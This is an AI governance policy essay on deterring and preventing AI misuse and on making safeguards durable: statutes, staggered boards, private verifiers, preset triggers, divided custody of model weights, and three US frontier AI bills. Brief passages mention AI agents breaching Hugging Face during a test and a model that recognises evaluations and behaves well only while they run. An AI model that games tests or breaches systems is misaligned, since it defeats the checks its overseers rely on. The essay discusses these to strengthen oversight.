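Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect deterrence to work on everyone. They write that MAIM requires states to restrict dangerous AI capabilities to "rational actors". For terrorists and other unpredictable groups, they rely on preventing access to weapons, which does not depend on what the group wants.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, was hard to deter because it did not regard mass death as a cost in the way a government would. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that his followers would survive, and taught that killing could save a victim's soul. Threats changed the cult's tactics but not its aims. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound, the cult destroyed much of its stock. In March, expecting police raids, it made more and attacked the subway, partly to disrupt the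 investigation. Police pressure may have brought the attack forward.

People often call such a group irrational, which can mean either that it has unusual aims or that it reasons badly. Aum had unusual aims but pursued many of them practically, recruiting trained chemists and buying materials through front companies. Nixon's aims in 1974 were fairly ordinary, and the worry was that he might reason badly. In the model, unusual aims change the values of W, S and L, while poor reasoning distorts a leader's estimate of p.

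Clear warnings, delays and a rule requiring several officials to agree can protect against a leader who has misunderstood the situation, but they do little against a group that understands the consequences and wants them. Better information could even make that group more dangerous by helping it correct its mistakes.

Aum's many mistakes saved lives. Its anthrax attack in 1993 failed, apparently because the group used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. The sarin it used in Tokyo was impure, and members released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. An AI system that could explain what had gone wrong would help such a group correct some of its mistakes, so prevention has to cover access to expert help as well as to chemicals and germs.

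Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of prevention:

- *Tracking chips.* Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and require owners to report every resale or move. The chips could check their own location and stop working without a regularly renewed licence.
- *Protecting knowledge.* Developers would guard model weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, and states would agree not to allow the open release of models with the skills of an expert virologist.
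- *Controlling use.* Companies would verify customers and train models to refuse requests for help with weapons.

Restricting access to chips and model weights works better against a small group than against a state. A cult would struggle to obtain thousands of chips, though it might need only a few to run a model that someone else had trained. If a faction with Aum Shinrikyo's aims took over a government, it would inherit the government's chips and perhaps its model weights, so the restrictions would no longer stop it.

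Location checks would help little after such a takeover, because they can place a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and the chip would still be in the right country. Expiring licences would be more useful, because the issuer could refuse to renew them and gradually shut the chips down. But the issuer could also use this power to cripple a lawful government's computers during a trade dispute. An assessor therefore has to ask who issues the licences and how that body could misuse them.

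## Making safeguards outlast the people who set them up

A safeguard tends to last when removing it takes the agreement of several people who don't all leave office together. Each of the many ways to arrange this protects against some failures and makes others worse, so the choice depends on which failures seem most likely.

| Design | Real or proposed instance | Failures it can survive | Failures it can worsen |
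| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute instead of executive order | California's SB 53 | Change of government, new owners of a developer | Misuse by a later government that inherits the powers |
| Board with staggered terms | California's utility regulator | A single election | Capture, because compromised members also stay |
| Overlapping rules in several jurisdictions | State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Change of government or capture in one place | Confusion in an emergency about who is in charge |
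| Licensed private verifiers | The FRONTIER Act | A government tester that loses its staff or budget | Capture, if developers choose and pay the verifiers |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Mehta's "safety buffers" | Lobbying or loss of nerve at the moment of decision | Gaming by developers |
| Divided custody of model weights | The internet's master signing key | A coup, a disloyal executive | Deadlock when someone must act quickly |
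| Protected reporting by staff | SB 53's ban on retaliation | Concealment by a developer, new leaders | Leaks of dangerous information |
| Limits agreed among developers | OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 | A hostile or idle government | Collusion, and collapse if one developer leaves |

### Laws, boards and overlapping jurisdictions

A statute is harder to repeal than an executive order, but officials may still be able to defeat it by doing nothing. In November 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the voluntary testing in President Trump's June order mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA 30 days to review a new model, and the agency could extend the review by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could release the model if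 the government missed its deadline.

A president who disliked testing could get around that law without repealing it, because the NSA could let the deadline pass without examining the models. If models instead could not be released until officials approved them, officials could hold up a critic's product indefinitely. A better rule might send the case to a court when officials miss the deadline, and the court could extend the wait if it saw evidence of danger.

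A new leader takes longer to gain control of an agency whose members serve staggered terms. California's Public Utilities Commission has five members, whose six-year terms end at different times. The governor appoints them, but only the legislature can remove them, so a new governor usually inherits most of the commission. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect the members of a powerful federal AI regulator from removal by the president. But the ruling concerns the president's powers, so a state could still set up an AI commission like California's. Such a commission can still be vulnerable to capture. In 2014, emails revealed improper private dealings between California's commission officials and PG&E, a utility they regulated.

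Overlapping laws protect against the failure of any one government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut protects employees who report risks, according to Tam's *United States*. If a new governor of Illinois stopped enforcing its law, a developer active in all four states would still face the other three states' laws.

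California may soon go much further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom. The state could order a model's shutdown in an emergency, put every major developer under independent evaluators, and cap the computing power a company devotes to AI doing AI research. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. The change of governor is a mild test of durability, since both men are Democrats and the legislature has not yet voted.

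The main objection to overlap is cost. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argued in a debate that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a serious problem for consumer rules that cover thousands of companies, but less so for rules on frontier models, which only a handful of very rich companies train.

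### Licensed private verifiers

The best-known proposal for private oversight is Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by users misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

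This design could preserve expertise when a government loses interest in it. If a president dismissed CAISI's staff, the verifiers would still have their own staff, clients and test equipment. Ball also recommends regulating the company rather than the model. Rules that define frontier models by the computation used in their initial training missed some "reasoning" models, which developers improved mainly by further training. A rule about companies would have covered those models.

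Protection from liability gives developers little incentive to join if judges rarely hold them liable for misuse. It also gives little incentive to a developer close to bankruptcy, which may not expect to survive long enough for a plaintiff to collect.

Competition among verifiers creates another problem if developers can shop around. Suppose each of five honest verifiers has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that needed only one certificate and could try all five would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting one. The government could prevent this by assigning the verifier or by making developers disclose every failed attempt.

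How evaluators are paid also matters. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Even under these rules, an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Most of that pressure would disappear if all developers paid into a common fund and the regulator used it to pay the evaluators.

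Private verifiers look more useful as a second set of testers than as a replacement for government ones. Their supporters argue that government is too slow. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation where Ball is a fellow, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier developers to serve, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the security clearances for some of the work.

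### Rules against capture

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Bank regulators used to examine one bank at a time and missed risks building up across all of them. Mehta sees the same gap in AI and proposes a government coordinator that would collect reports from all developers about the models they use internally.

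Four of the paper's rules address capture directly:

- Officials would have to wait before taking a job at a developer.
- They would publish their private meetings with companies.
- Several interests would sit on the panels that write the rules.
- The regulator would employ enough machine learning experts to check developers' claims.

The waiting period may be the weakest of these measures in practice, because specialists are scarce and some would turn down a government job that came with one. In-house expertise is probably more useful.

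Mehta also suggests a way of counting test hours that would make some capture visible. Each evaluator's hours (h) are multiplied by a weight for independence (ι) and another for access to the model (α):

weighted hours = Σ h × ι × α

As an illustration, the paper gives testing hours an access weight of 1.0 if the tester has full access to the model's weights and internals, and 0.2 if the tester has only an ordinary customer's access. If an outside tester with an independence weight of 1 spends 400 hours on a model, this counts as 400 hours with full access and 80 with customer access. A model with few weighted hours faces stricter controls, so its developer benefits from giving outside testers more access. The method still relies on an honest regulator to set the access and independence weights.

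Unusually, the proposal also treats the regulator as a possible threat. A coordinator could use safety reports to spy on developers, demand back doors or punish a company that is out of political favour. Mehta would therefore legally restrict how officials use the reports and keep model weights and user data out of them. Companies could challenge major decisions in court, and the system would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

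### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger specifies in advance what will happen when a model crosses a set threshold, so that nobody has to find the courage to act later. Mehta's safety buffers are controls, such as network isolation, slower deployment and extra audits, that tighten as a model's estimated "blast radius" grows. The blast radius is the effective computation behind the model multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A dangerous test result could tighten the controls immediately.

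Developers would have an incentive to understate their scores, as banks did with their risk estimates. Bank regulators responded by barring banks that use their own models from reporting risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes standard tables that would play the same role for AI. The controls would also relax when progress slowed, which might help them survive changes of government, but that benefit is doubtful for now because there has been no slow period.

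Mehta concedes that these metrics are estimates built on estimates and might give false assurance. They are also untested, and Mehta plans to try them out in exercises.

A trigger can also fail to cover the event that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Checking a proposed trigger against past incidents is an easy way to find such gaps.

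### Divided custody and protected staff

Divided custody means that no single person or office can release an asset. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, uses it to protect the master key that guards the address system against forgery. Each of its two American sites has seven volunteers from different countries, and at least three must take part before staff can use the key there. A separate group of seven holds the means to recover the key from a backup, and five of them must cooperate to do so.

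If a developer split the key to its archived weights among several countries and institutions, no executive, buyer or group of plotters could release the weights alone. But if access requires three of five keyholders to agree, any three can block it by refusing, even when investigators urgently need the model.

Employees can reveal a breach that divided custody and outside tests both miss. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, one of whom said they believed the reason was "prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. This is one side of a dispute, and the dismissals may have had other causes. Still, colleagues who believe the account will hesitate before reporting anything.

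Legal protection does little for whistleblowers who can report only to a captured agency that is unwilling to act. The law should offer at least two recipients who answer to different people, such as a state attorney general and a congressional committee. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection could win a supermajority in Congress, so it may be one of the easiest safeguards to pass with enough votes to override a veto. Reports about weapons or codebreaking would need a secure channel, because a public complaint could spread dangerous information.

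### Limits agreed among developers

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards that would keep people in control of AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want developers to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

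Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, which would make an agreement easier to monitor.

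Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it as a measure could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, because this can add skills without improving text prediction. His objection is strong enough that perplexity should be at most one of several measures.

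Limits that developers agree among themselves don't need government support, so they could outlast a hostile president, but they do need every leading developer to take part. If five companies each had an independent 5% yearly chance of leaving, and one departure ended the agreement, it would have a 77% chance of lasting a year and a 46% chance of lasting three. One risk is that a company's new leaders will withdraw. Jensen Huang signed the White House accord for Nvidia in September and resigned in November during a security scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly.

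The limits could last longer if they served as a first draft of a law. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation with safety thresholds that developers would have to meet before going further. The legislation might also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A statute would bind even a developer that had left the agreement, and it would largely answer the antitrust objection.

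### Why duplication helps less than it seems

Several of these designs add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that three in ten of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. The 10% then divides into 3% from the shared cause and 7% from separate causes:

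- both fail from the shared cause: 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%
- both fail from separate causes: 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49%
- total: about 3.5%

The backup is still worth having because it cuts the risk from 10% to 3.5%. But that is three and a half times the risk that simple multiplication suggests, and further copies barely reduce it.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if three in ten failures share a cause |
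| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.002% |

Adding copies cannot bring the risk below 3%, because the shared cause disables all of them. Making two safeguards less alike can reduce the risk further. If only 15% of failures shared a cause, two safeguards would fail together 2.2% of the time (0.015 + 0.085²).

Nobody has measured the shared fraction for AI safeguards, and three in ten is only an illustration. Mehta suggests looking for shared causes across developers in common cloud providers, training data, test suites and outside tools, and in staff who move between companies. One warning sign would be the same jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) working on two developers' models within a short period.

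Separate institutions can fail from the same cause. CAISI and the NSA both answer to the president, so one decision could stop both from testing. An evaluator run by a US state could keep testing after that decision, but it might use the same tests on the same copy of the model. If the model recognised the tests and behaved well only while they ran, the federal and state evaluators would both pass it.

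The most obvious way for overlapping state laws to fail together is for Congress to override them all with one statute. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that this provision made it worse than nothing as written. The calculation supports his concern. A federal law that replaced three state laws would leave one safeguard instead of three, so it would need to be considerably more reliable than any of them.

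### The three bills before Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main designs | Strongest against | Most exposed to |
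| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Statute, private verifiers, overlap with state laws | Loss of the government's own testers | Capture of the verifiers, weak rules |
| MONITOR Act | Statute, approval before release, private verifiers, overlap with state laws | Developers that release first and answer questions later | Misuse by officials who withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Statute, government evaluators inside companies, limits on pace, overlap with state laws | Capture through verifiers' fees, races between developers | A hostile or abusive commerce secretary |

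*The FRONTIER Act* is the least demanding of the three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would have an under secretary of commerce license the verifiers and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work over an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also have barred states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision of 19 November turned the federal rules into a minimum that states can exceed. This makes the bill much more durable, because a hostile federal administration could no longer leave developers without rules.

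*The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, so a release would be blocked if the department did nothing. This protects the public if the department is understaffed, but it gives officials the most leverage over a company they dislike. A president who opposed regulation could have the department approve everything. In September, Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Their independence would depend heavily on who chose and paid them.

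*The SAFE AI Act* is the strongest of the three as written. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public use. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep to them. The Act is the only one with a formal Republican backer.

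The bill's timetable is a weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. In the meantime, an official could stop a model before there were detailed standards to judge it by. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and describes the emergency authority as targeted, so the final wording matters a great deal. The delay also exposes the bill to a presidential election. If the president signed it in July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

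All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which is a weakness because a president can replace the department's leaders at will. The best combination would probably take government evaluators from the SAFE AI Act, have the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers repeat some of the evaluators' tests, and let a court review any order to block a model. Stronger state laws would remain as a backup. Such a bill would be harder to pass than to design, because the president could veto it.

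### The cost of durable rules

A rule that is hard to repeal could also be hard to fix, as Anthropic's draft bill shows. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. If Congress passed such a law and the threshold proved too high, the developers who benefited would need only 41 senators to block a change.

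AI also makes good rules go out of date quickly. Suppose hostile governments repeal initially useful rules after ten years on average, technical change makes them useless after three, and legislators take another four years to remove or replace an outdated one. The table shows the average outcome if the chance of each event stays constant over time, leaving out the effects of any replacement rule.

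| Design | Useful years | Outdated years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rule | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Everything twice as hard to change | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Duty twice as hard to repeal, details corrected within a year on average | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever technical change outpaces politics. Making the whole rule harder to change keeps it useful for about four more months, but also keeps it in force for almost four more years while it is outdated. The design in the last row, which makes the duty hard to change but the details easy to correct, performs best. The statute should also set a minimum that a hostile regulator can't go below.

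*Review dates* force someone to look at a rule again. Mehta proposes revising the reporting categories at least once a year, with a faster route for new dangers. By contrast, Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies that would need reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Ten years is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

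*Sunset clauses* end a rule unless legislators renew it. They favour the rule's opponents, who only have to delay renewal. A 2015 law that protected American companies when they shared information about cyberattacks had wide support, but it lapsed in September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. Sunsets are therefore a poor fit for duties to test and report, which work best without interruption. They suit powers that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as the power to order a model shut down in an emergency.

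A sunset clause can protect safety when it applies to a ban on state laws. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act would have returned power to the states if Congress did nothing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, still thought three years was too long, calling it "a lifetime in AI," according to Keith.

*Notice periods* keep a safeguard in place while people argue about ending it. They can't stop a determined government or company, but they give employees, courts and customers time to react. SB 53 requires notice only after a developer changes its safety framework. Requiring 30 days' notice before any weakening would add little work for a careful developer, and the attorney general could object while the old safeguard still applied. The law would need an exception for urgent fixes that make a model safer.
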